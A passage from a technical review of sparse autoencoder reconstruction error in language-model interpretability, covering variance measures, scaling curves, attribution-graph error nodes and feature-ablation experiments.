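SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the reported FVU is only about 1 − s times the FVU outside that direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, where s is about 0.999, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left unexplained 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

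They also checked public dictionaries, comparing the FVU outside the dominant direction with the total FVU.

| Dictionaries | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's for GPT-2 | 1.02–1.05 |
| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope, all activations | 98.8 |
| Qwen Scope, without the largest activations | about 1.03 |

For Qwen Scope, leaving out about 0.8 per cent of the activations removed nearly all of the discrepancy. Centring and rescaling each activation lowered the ratio for one GPT-2 dictionary from 10.9 to 1.03. Dropping the first token reduces the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but leaves it at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

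Researchers should report both the total error and the error outside the dominant direction, because the choice between them can reverse a comparison. When Delisle and Tan rescaled the principal components of Qwen-2.5-7B's activations before training the dictionary, the error outside the dominant direction fell by 39 per cent, but the total error rose to 2.4 times its former value.

### Predicting the remainder from the activation

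Engels and colleagues set the method for analysing the unexplained part of an activation in a 2024 preprint that has since passed peer review. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. In these models, a dominant direction has little effect on the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and dropped the early tokens, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

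The first regression predicts the remainder's squared length from the activation. Its R² was between 0.70 and 0.95 across the reported combinations of model, layer, width and L0, with a weaker fit in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the activation's length or the model's loss on the token, did much worse.

A linear probe can predict the squared length of the remainder if the remainder consists of features that the dictionary has not learned. Suppose these features have perpendicular directions and each is either off or on at a fixed value. A feature with value 3 adds 9 to the squared length whenever it is on, and the probe can add the same 9 by multiplying the activation's component along that feature's direction by 3. The prediction becomes approximate if the directions overlap slightly or the values vary.

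The second regression predicts the remainder itself, as a matrix times the activation plus a constant vector. Its R², averaged over the dimensions, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for dictionaries with more latents or a higher L0. The paper summarizes this as about half of the remainder being predictable. Shi and colleagues point out that the average weights every dimension equally, so it may differ from the predictable share of the remainder's total variance.

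Shrinkage alone would make the remainder predictable, because the remainder would point in the same direction as the activation. But the predicted remainder had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation, so shrinkage doesn't fully explain why the remainder was predictable.

### The linear and nonlinear parts

Engels and colleagues call the predicted vector linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activation's variance that neither the SAE nor the linear prediction explains. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the SAE's width grew at a fixed L0, while the linear part shrank. The same happened on individual tokens. In four other layers, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, although few dictionaries were available for those layers.

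To explain this, they model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can describe. The remainder then has three sources:

remainder = missing features + dense component + errors in the learned features

A linear map can recover the missing features and the dense component to the extent that they occupy different dimensions from the learned features. It can't easily recover errors in the learned features, because these errors depend on the SAE's nonlinear encoder. A wider dictionary learns more of the missing features, so the linear part of the unexplained activation shrinks. The nonlinear part stays constant if the errors in the learned features don't shrink with width.

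A test of this account used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, so that every feature was known, and passed them through the same SAE with some latents removed. Noise added to the input represented the dense component, and noise added to the output represented errors in the learned features. The method's estimates correlated with the amounts of noise added at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the errors.

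However, the method failed on a sum of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. The researchers removed some of the features and added no noise, so the learned features had no errors to detect. The method's estimate of the nonlinear part was still above zero, and it was largest when they had removed an intermediate share of the features. They think the method failed because random vectors are a poor substitute for real activations.

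A short calculation explains the pattern. Suppose the missing features carry a share p of the activation's variance, all features are independent, and their directions are spread evenly over the space. The missing and learned features then occupy the same dimensions, and the best linear prediction of the missing part is p times the activation. This leaves p(1 − p) of the activation's variance unpredicted, which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at ¼ when p is ½.

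Ordinary linear features can therefore produce a large "nonlinear" part by overlapping the dictionary's learned features. In this idealized case, the nonlinear FVU would be 0.21 at a total FVU of 0.31 and 0.17 at a total of 0.22, so it would fall more slowly than the total. Real activations don't fit this case closely. At a total FVU of 0.31, it predicts an R² of 0.31 for the remainder, but regressions on a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with about that FVU explained roughly half of the remainder's variance. Some of the missing structure must therefore be easier to separate from the learned features than random directions are.

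### Whether the two parts differ

Engels and colleagues found that, across 329 dictionaries, the squared length of the linear part was easier to predict from the activation than that of the nonlinear part. One would expect this if the linear part contained more unlearned features, but the split itself also contributes, because the linear part is by definition a linear function of the activation.

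A more direct test was to train a new SAE on each part. The test used a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, because its two parts were nearly equal in size. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on the linear part had an FVU of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the nonlinear part. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. The linear part is somewhat better suited to a sparse dictionary, but the difference is small, and both new SAEs left more than half of the variance in their targets unexplained. Both parts raised the model's prediction error roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

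The researchers then tried to reduce the nonlinear part by keeping the decoder directions and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, which chooses the active latents for each activation by a step-by-step search. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Dictionaries for the preceding attention layer, MLP and residual stream did better, predicting 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear part. Some of what one layer's dictionary misses can therefore be predicted from the components that feed into that layer.

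### The curve for larger dictionaries

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve whose coefficients Shi and colleagues give as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

| Latents | Falling term | FVU | Relative size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.186 | 0.43 |

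Doubling the width reduces the falling term by about 20 per cent and leaves the constant unchanged. Widening the dictionary 64-fold, from 16,384 latents to about a million, shortens the typical error only from 56 to 47 per cent of the centred activation's length. Reaching an FVU of 0.20 would take about 16 million latents.

The linear and nonlinear parts of the remainder were nearly equal at the smallest width, so the nonlinear FVU there was about 0.155. If it stayed at that level, it would make up about 70 per cent of the remainder at a million latents. Because the fitted constant is slightly higher than the nonlinear part, Engels and colleagues infer that some linear error would persist in even the largest dictionaries.

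The constant is an extrapolation, and a power law without one would pass through nearly the same points. If that power law is set to match the fitted curve at 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents, the two differ by only 0.01 at 131,072. At a billion latents, it gives an FVU of 0.12, compared with 0.19 for the curve with the constant. The measured widths are therefore weak evidence about whether the unexplained variance would eventually reach zero.

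The form of the curve comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which fitted the reconstruction error at one layer of a GPT-4-series model, five-sixths of the way through the network. They started with a power law in the dictionary's width, then added a constant after testing a wider range of dictionaries and finding that the error levelled off. In their fit, the constant and the exponent both depend on L0, and widening the dictionary helps more when more latents are active.

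The exponent also varies from layer to layer. Zaher and colleagues fitted curves without a constant term to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The benefit of extra width started large near the input, fell to its lowest in the middle layers, and peaked about five-sixths of the way through the model. A curve fitted to one layer is therefore a poor predictor of the curve for another.

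### Why the error might level off

Gao and colleagues suggested that activations contain a dense, unstructured component similar to random noise. As a control, they trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. The error scaled as dictionary width to the power of about −0.04 on the noise and −0.26 on the real activations. If those exponents held throughout, a dictionary 64 times as wide would cut the error by about 15 per cent on the noise and two-thirds on the activations.

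Sparse dictionaries reconstruct noise poorly because it has no preferred directions. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, 60 fixed directions capture only about 1.7 per cent of the noise's variance. Choosing the best 60 from a larger dictionary captures more, but the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the dictionary's width. The error from a noise-like component would therefore fall so slowly that it would look almost constant over the measured widths. The control shows that such a component could produce the observed curve, but not that activations contain one.

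Curved features may also explain some of the error. Suppose a feature's value moves the activation around a circle, and the dictionary covers the circle with evenly spaced latents, one of which is active at a time. With ten latents, the average squared error is about 3 per cent of the feature's squared length, and with a hundred it is about 0.03 per cent. So curvature alone doesn't imply an error that remains however many latents are added, as Shi and colleagues also note. But the number of latents needed rises quickly with the number of dimensions. On a curved surface with ten dimensions, halving the squared error this way takes about 32 times as many latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers a regime in which such surfaces use up so many latents that an SAE learns far fewer features than it has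 latents.

Zaher and colleagues tested how curvature affects reconstruction error, using 150 artificial surfaces whose curvature and number of dimensions they could vary separately. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell with width, explaining 82 per cent of the variation in that rate on surfaces with at least seven dimensions. Curvature was the better predictor of the error at the largest width they trained, explaining 51 per cent of its variation compared with 23 per cent for the number of dimensions. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost perfectly.

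There is less evidence from Gemma, where only six layers had enough dictionary widths to fit a constant. Within each model, the layers with more curvature and more dimensions had larger constants, but with three layers per model this could easily be a coincidence. The amount of training also varied with width in Gemma Scope, which could affect the shape of the curves.

Rare features explain the falling part of the curve better than they explain the constant. If the feature ranked r by importance contributes variance proportional to r^(−1.3), a dictionary that learns the first n features misses a share proportional to about n^(−0.3), and this exponent is close to the fitted one. That share goes to zero as n grows, so rare features produce a constant only if no dictionary learns them, or if the share declines even more slowly and looks constant over the measured range.

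The last possibility is fitting error. Latents that never activate reduce the effective width, training may stop too early, and the encoder may choose the wrong latents. The gradient pursuit test suggests that the encoder is a minor cause in Gemma Scope, since a better search reduced the FVU by at most 5 per cent. But the test kept the decoder directions fixed, so it can't rule out errors in those directions.

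These explanations are compatible, and no one has published a measurement of how much each contributes to the constant. Dense structure, curved features and overlapping missing features can all contribute to the nonlinear part, so it doesn't correspond to any one explanation.

### Newer and narrower dictionaries

Some of the remainder comes from avoidable choices in training. On tokens with massive activations, Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active latents partly to rebuild the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan therefore removed that direction before training and added it back to the output. This reduced the FVU outside that direction by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models tested. A substantial part remained unexplained, since the standard SAEs had missed between 12 and 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.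 The dictionaries were fairly small, with four latents per dimension, and were trained on five million activations.

Another approach is to train the dictionary on text from a single subject. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. Their dictionaries explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries across the range of L0. A dictionary for one subject doesn't need latents for other subjects, so it can learn features that are too rare in general text for a general dictionary to learn.

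The comparison has some weaknesses. The medical text had a uniform format, which makes it easier to reconstruct. The researchers also trained on 49 million of the corpus's roughly 50 million tokens, which leaves little unseen text for testing.

They repeated the regressions of Engels and colleagues and found that the remainder was harder to predict linearly than Gemma Scope's, as one would expect if the medical dictionaries had learned more of the missing features. Whether the nonlinear part shrank is less clear, because the paper describes it as smaller but also reports a higher nonlinear FVU, which would mean that it took up more of the activation's variance.

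A specialized dictionary could still be useful for a proof about a narrow set of inputs, because it leaves a smaller disturbance to bound. However, a low FVU on medical questions doesn't guarantee a low FVU on any other text.

### Why the remainder does not measure interference

The size of the remainder and the amount of interference can vary independently. In the triangle example, a dictionary with the three correct directions and values rebuilds every activation exactly, so its FVU is zero, yet each pair of features overlaps by −½. If all the features are perpendicular and the dictionary contains only half of them, the remainder is large but the features don't interfere.

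The lower bound on total squared overlap, d(d − m)/m, doesn't imply the fitted constant either. The bound applies when a linear readout recovers the values of d features from m dimensions. An SAE uses a nonlinear encoder, and FVU measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activation rather than how well it recovers feature values. The scaling curve also varies with the dictionary's width, which the researcher chooses, while d is the unknown number of features in the model. Widening the dictionary changes neither d nor m. Shi and colleagues conclude that linking the constant to superposition would require further assumptions and a separate argument.

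Superposition can still affect the remainder indirectly. Overlapping features make it harder for the encoder to choose the right latents, and the resulting errors go into the remainder. But the remainder also contains features the dictionary lacks and possibly dense structure, so its size doesn't measure the effect of overlap alone.

The remainder's contribution to a neuron's input is its dot product with the neuron's input weights, so remainders with the same FVU can contribute very different amounts. Suppose an activation in Gemma 2 9B has an FVU of 0.2 and 60 active features of equal size in perpendicular directions. If the remainder points in a random direction relative to the weights, it typically contributes about 6 per cent as much as a feature aligned with the weights would. If the remainder is itself aligned with the weights, it contributes nearly four times as much as such a feature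 would.

A researcher can measure this contribution directly by taking the dot product on each token and recording its spread and largest value. A disturbance bound depends on the largest value, which a wider dictionary may not reduce much. Engels and colleagues found that multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well, so the two dictionaries had large errors on mostly the same tokens.

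## How much behaviour depends on the unexplained remainder

FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, not by how much it affects the model's output. Later layers may respond weakly to a high-variance direction and strongly to a low-variance one. To find out how much behaviour depends on the remainder, a researcher has to remove it and see how the output changes, or trace its influence through the network to the output.

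### High variance, little effect

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small. The standard kind learns to reconstruct the activation. The output of the end-to-end kind replaces the activation in the model, and training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal predictions and the resulting ones. The third kind is trained like the end-to-end kind, with an added penalty for changing the activations in later layers.

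For layer 10, the researchers mapped the latents' directions in two dimensions. One region contained 593 latents from the standard dictionary and only 2 from the third kind. The latents in this region had no obvious common meaning, but they pointed away from the first principal component, which is almost exactly the direction of the very large activations on the first token of a passage. The third kind of dictionary reproduced this component accurately on the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly on later ones (0.262).

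To test whether the poor reproduction mattered, the researchers replaced the component on every later token with its value from another passage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was only 0.01, the lowest among the first 30 principal components. After the first token, the exact value along this direction therefore has almost no effect on the output, although a standard SAE is trained to reconstruct it accurately.

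The 593 latents are about 2 per cent of the roughly 33,000 in use in that dictionary. Some were individually interpretable, so not all were wasted. The test used only values that the component takes on other text, and a much larger change might not be harmless.

The difference between reconstructing activations well and preserving the model's behaviour is clearer in the three dictionaries for layer 6. The table gives the average length of the reconstruction relative to the activation, excluding the first token, and the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

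| Training | L0 | Relative length | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69 | 0.92 | 0.145 |
| End to end | 28 | 0.31 | 0.144 |
| End to end, with later layers | 37 | 0.56 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end dictionary's reconstructions were only 31 per cent as long as the original activations, so their error was at least 69 per cent of the activations' length. Even so, they did no more damage than the standard dictionary's reconstructions. This is possible partly because the model rescales the residual stream before reading from it, which can undo the shrinkage.

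However, the purely end-to-end dictionary produced very different activations in the later layers, and its latents changed substantially with the random seed. It may have led to the same predictions through different computations, so a small increase in loss does not show that a dictionary has captured the model's own computation.

### Low variance, large effect

The opposite case comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated how a small change in an activation affects the model's tendency to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts, which gave one direction per token at each layer. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

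The researchers then made a vector for each of many concepts. They asked the model to talk about the concept, recorded the activation just before it answered, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into the best approximation they could build from 16 token directions and the remainder. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

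To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced one part of the chosen item with the same part of an item outside the model's ten most likely answers. They rescaled all the changes to the same size. Swapping the small part brought the new item into the top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the large part and 88 per cent for the single token directions themselves.

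The rescaling favours the small part. That part has 6.5 per cent of the variance and about a quarter of the vector's length, so without rescaling the large part would be nearly four times as long. But scale alone doesn't explain the difference. In a related experiment, the researchers injected a concept and asked the model what it detected, and the large part produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

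The result is less surprising than the percentages suggest, because the researchers chose the token directions for their effect on the model's words. The test covers only naming a concept. The model could still write fluently and parse its input with these directions suppressed, so the rest of the activation supports other behaviour. The researchers also separated the token directions from the rest of the activation, rather than a dictionary's reconstruction from its remainder. But if a dictionary missed a component like this one, a remainder with 7 per cent of the variance could contain most of what the model needs to name the concept.

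### Inserting the reconstruction

Braun and colleagues used the most direct measurement for the results in the table. The researcher runs the model on held-out text and records its predictions, then runs it again with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation at one layer. The later layers then compute without the remainder, so the change in the output is the remainder's effect.

Researchers commonly express the change as an increase in loss or as a KL divergence. The increase in loss compares the probabilities that the two runs give to the token that comes next. The KL divergence compares their whole distributions, so it also reflects changes among the other tokens. For example, suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence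 is about 0.42 nats. A researcher who wants to know whether the model still behaves the same way should report both.

Inserting one reconstruction tests one layer. When a researcher replaces many layers at once, errors in earlier layers alter the inputs to later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, averaged over layers. When it replaced every MLP, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers made the test harder by choosing prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the match would probably be higher on ordinary text.

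### Why percentages of recovered loss are hard to compare

Many papers convert the increase in loss into a percentage called loss recovered. If L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction and L_abl is the loss after ablating the activation, the score is

(L_abl − L_SAE) / (L_abl − L)

A score of 100 per cent means the reconstruction does no damage, and 0 per cent means it is no better than the ablation. The score depends heavily on what the researcher ablates and how. Zero ablation can be extremely harmful because the model may never encounter a zero vector in normal use. Mean ablation is usually less harmful because it preserves what all tokens have in common.

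GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.139 on the text that Braun and colleagues used, and their standard layer 6 dictionary added 0.145. The post-ablation losses below are invented to show the effect of the denominator.

| Assumed ablation | Loss after ablation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, as bad as random guessing | 10.8 | 98% |
| Mean ablation | 7.0 | 96% |
| Ablation of one unimportant sublayer | 3.44 | 52% |

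The loss rises by 0.145 nats in all three rows. The first two scores look excellent, but this increase means that the model's typical probability for the correct token, measured by the geometric mean, has fallen by more than an eighth. The third row shows why scores for a sublayer and for the whole residual stream are not comparable. Ablating a single sublayer may raise the loss only slightly, which leaves a small denominator, while ablating the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers have computed.

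Engels and colleagues use another denominator, the gap between the reconstruction and the normal model. They report the percentage of this gap that closes when they add part of the remainder back to the reconstruction. This suits their purpose, but their percentage means something different from the one in the table. The increase in nats doesn't depend on a denominator, so it should accompany any percentage.

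### Whether SAE errors are worse than random ones

A given increase in loss could mean that the remainder is large, or that it contains something unusually important. To tell these explanations apart, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions in 2024 with random points at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the reconstructions changed the predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. He called the errors pathological. If he was right, SAEs were systematically losing information that the model uses.

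Engels and colleagues summarize two replies, one by Heimersheim and Mendel and the other Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). Both found that the gap disappeared when the baseline followed the differences between random activations instead of a uniformly random direction.

The baseline probably matters so much because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the later layers have learned from activations with that shape. If those layers responded to only 100 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a perturbation with no preferred direction would typically put 13 per cent of its squared length into those dimensions, and the rest would have no effect. If the activations also varied mostly in those 100 dimensions, a difference between two activations would put most of its length there and do much more damage at the same size. An SAE error with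 the same shape as the activations would also do more damage, even if it did not single out anything important.

A realistic baseline is hard to build. Lee describes the baselines in Heimersheim's earlier experiments as flawed because they subtracted the original activation. Moving from an activation x part of the way towards another activation y gives (1 − α)x + αy, which weakens everything in x as well as adding something from y. This can make the baseline too harmful, so that the SAE error seems mild in comparison. Lee and Heimersheim therefore used a direction that doesn't involve the original activation. Even against this baseline, the KL divergence for SAE errors no longer looked pathologically high.

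The same experiments perturbed activations along the directions of single latents. Latents from sparser dictionaries had larger effects, and whether the effect exceeded the baseline depended on the type of SAE and its L0. Latents from end-to-end dictionaries did not affect the output more than those from standard ones, even though Braun and colleagues needed fewer of them to preserve the model's performance.

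The replies remove the evidence that SAE errors are especially harmful, but the errors can still do harm, since a realistic perturbation of the same size can also change the predictions considerably. The comparison also averages over tokens. In Gurnee's data, many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random point, while others did far more.

In later tests by Engels and colleagues, the linear and nonlinear parts of the remainder each did damage roughly in proportion to its size. So a single direction can have far more or far less effect than its variance implies, but these differences may largely average out over a large remainder. If so, FVU is a reasonable first estimate of the average damage, but a poor guide to the damage to any particular behaviour.

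### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Inserting a reconstruction measures the total effect of the remainder but doesn't show which parts of a computation depend on it. *Circuit Tracing* keeps the remainder and follows its influence through a graph. For a single prompt, the researchers replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction and add back the prediction error as a fixed vector for each token and layer. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The resulting model exactly reproduces the original output on that prompt, and the input to each latent is a sum of direct contributions from earlier parts of the model.

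The graph has a node for each token embedding, active latent, error vector and likely output. Each edge is one of these direct contributions. Nothing in the graph explains where the errors come from, so error nodes have edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, and any explanation traced back to an error node stops there.

To score a graph, the researchers take the size of every edge, ignoring its sign, and rescale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, its square gives the influence along two-step paths, its cube along three-step paths, and so on. Adding these up gives the total influence of every node on the output:

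B = A + A² + A³ + …

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from latents and tokens rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. A path that starts at an error node and passes through several latents does not count towards the replacement score but counts partially towards the completeness score.

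The scores below come from example graphs of the same prompt on the 18-layer model, each using transcoders with 10 million latents in total.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the remainder supplies about a fifth of the input to an influential node in both graphs. The replacement scores differ because the unexplained share compounds along a path. If 80 per cent of the input to every node is explained, 64 per cent of the influence remains after two steps and 41 per cent after four.

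Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths because one latent can write to many later layers, without needing a similar latent in each layer to pass its information on. In another pair of example graphs, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the replacement scores in the table. The cross-layer transcoder's advantage in these examples therefore seems to come mostly from shorter paths rather than from a smaller remainder at each step.

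Shorter paths can also be misleading. On a prompt about capital cities, the separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated steps. If the original model does go through those steps, the cross-layer transcoder's graph describes it less faithfully despite scoring better.

### What the scores mean for a circuit

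A replacement score of 0.61 means that 39 per cent of the influence on the output begins at error nodes. A circuit taken from that graph cannot fully explain the computation, even if it includes every latent. The score ignores signs, so two large error contributions that cancel count as much as two that reinforce each other. It therefore can't be read as the percentage of behaviour explained.

Published circuits are usually much smaller than the full graph, and every node the researchers remove counts as error. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and completeness by about 20 per cent. For a prompt asking for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for the 55 nodes kept by the default setting. The simplified diagrams used to explain a mechanism leave out even more, including parts that are necessary but uninteresting, so the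 researchers deliberately did not score them.

A graph can also score high while leaving part of the computation unexplained, because the frozen attention patterns do not count as error. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traced the answer "B" to latents active on the correct option. It could not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on which tokens the attention heads attended to. In the companion study of the same model, the researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

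The error vectors guarantee an exact match with the original output, so the match isn't evidence for the circuit. The vectors are correct only for the activations on the prompt where they were measured. When the researchers perturbed the original model and the version with error vectors in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the disagreement grew over further layers. A proof about a set of inputs therefore can't treat the errors measured on one input as constants.

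The remainder may be largest where a safety claim most needs an explanation. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing malware in scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal latents. They note that this text was very unlike the transcoder's usual input.

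The individual edges are more useful than either score for a disturbance bound. The signed edges from error nodes to a latent add up to the remainder's exact contribution to that latent's input on the prompt. Suppose a latent switches on above 1.0 and its input is 1.2, of which error nodes supply 0.3. Without them the input would be 0.9 and the latent would be off, so the circuit depends on the remainder at this point, however complete the graph is overall. A search for the largest such contribution should include unusual text like the scrambled request.

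## Ablating and editing features to find off-target effects

Replacing activations with a dictionary's reconstruction removes everything the dictionary misses. Ablating a single feature that the dictionary does represent is a narrower test, and it can show what else in the model depends on that feature. If ablating a "Tuesday" feature weakens a later feature for barking, that is an off-target effect, and interference is one possible cause.

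### One ablation, step by step

The researcher first chooses a target feature to remove and a set of bystander features that the edit should leave alone. The bystanders should include some whose directions overlap the target's more than chance predicts, since these are the most likely to show interference, and some whose directions don't, for comparison.

The next step is to edit the activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), the procedure is to encode the activation, set the chosen latents to zero, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error. Without the last step, the experiment would also remove the unexplained remainder, whose effect could be much larger than that of one latent. Because the decoder is linear, editing one latent this way gives

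h′ = h − (aᵢ − r) dᵢ

where aᵢ is the target latent's value, dᵢ is its decoder direction and r is the replacement value: 0 for zero ablation, the latent's average for mean ablation, and its value on another passage for resample ablation. The choice matters most for attention heads and neurons, which are active on most tokens. If a latent has value 5 on one token in a hundred and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.05 and a random resample is 0 in 99 cases out of 100, so all three methods do nearly the same thing.

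Removing a latent has no effect on tokens where it is already inactive, which can make a feature look better isolated than it is. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested whether GPT-2 could complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The study selected latents that fire mainly for one name. Removing one of them lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits when the right name was the latent's own. It had almost no effect on other prompts, where the latent had little activation to remove. To find out how a feature would affect such prompts, the researcher has to insert it at a value it takes in ordinary text.

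Finally, the researcher runs the rest of the model and records the change in the output and in every bystander. The effect on bystanders in the same layer can be calculated without an experiment, because the input to latent j changes by exactly −(aᵢ − r)(dᵢ · eⱼ), where eⱼ is the latent's encoder vector. The experiment adds information about later layers. If the later dictionary is a TopK SAE, the researcher should record latent values before the SAE discards the smaller ones. Otherwise, when one latent drops out of the top k, another takes its place and appears to switch on even if its input has hardly changed.

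### Targets against bystanders

The results form a matrix with a row for each target and a column for each bystander. Each entry is the average change in the bystander over tokens where the target is active, divided by the bystander's typical value when active. The numbers below are invented.

| Removed | "barking" | "Monday" | "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | −0.60 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| "Tuesday" | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
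| Random direction, same length (typical size) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Signed averages can hide changes that cancel across tokens, so the researcher should also record the average and maximum size of the changes. A full matrix for a dictionary of 65,536 latents would have 4.3 billion entries, so in practice the researcher has to sample. Even a sample of 100 targets and 1,000 bystanders has 100,000 entries, and about 5,000 of them would pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance.

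The last row shows how much any edit of that size disturbs the bystanders. As with reconstruction errors, a uniformly random direction may be too weak a control, so removing other latents is a fairer comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* matches these control latents to the targets by how often and how strongly they fire. On one task that the model had to infer from examples in the prompt, removing nine selected latents lowered accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine matched latents lowered it to an average of 93.6 per cent.

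### Interference or a learned connection

An off-target effect is not necessarily interference. The model may have learned to use "dog" to compute "barking", in which case removing "dog" should weaken "barking". The matrix entry looks the same in both cases, so further controls are needed to tell them apart.

One control is to separate direct effects from downstream ones. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define the total effect of an edit as the change in the output when the rest of the network recomputes normally. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original value, so that the edit reaches the output only through the residual stream. Researchers can make the same distinction for a bystander in a later layer by freezing all the sublayers in between. If the change in the bystander disappears under freezing, it depended on an intermediate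 computation, and if it remains, it came through a virtual weight, which could be useful or spurious.

Another control uses pairs of features that are never active on the same token in a large sample. Using one to activate the other on that token would rarely help the model. If removing the target lowers the bystander's input, interference is the likely explanation. If it raises the input, as for "Tuesday" and "Monday" in the table, the target may have been suppressing an alternative, which is a legitimate function. These pairs also tend to exaggerate ordinary interference, as in the toy networks of Olah and colleagues, because training does little to keep the weights between them small.

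The researcher can also plot the size of each effect against the overlap between the target's and bystander's directions. Interference should grow with overlap, while a learned connection can be strong at any overlap. The plot alone is not conclusive, because models may place related features near each other, which would make learned connections more common at high overlap too.

A modified edit helps to tell the two apart. Suppose the target and bystander have directions w₁ and w₂ of length one with overlap c, and a later neuron reads along v = αw₁ + βw₂. If the target has value f, removing it changes the neuron's input by

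−f(α + βc)

The α term is the neuron's own connection to the target, and the βc term is interference with its input from the bystander. Subtracting f(w₁ − cw₂) instead leaves the readout along w₂ unchanged and changes the neuron's input by −fα(1 − c²). With f = 5, α = 0.5, β = 1 and c = 0.2, the ordinary ablation lowers the input by 3.5 and the modified ablation lowers it by 2.4, so overlap accounts for about a third of the original effect. The calculation depends on accurate feature directions, and α may itself be an interference weight. Checking whether α is one requires deleting that single connection and measuring the loss.

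### Swapping names, animals and places

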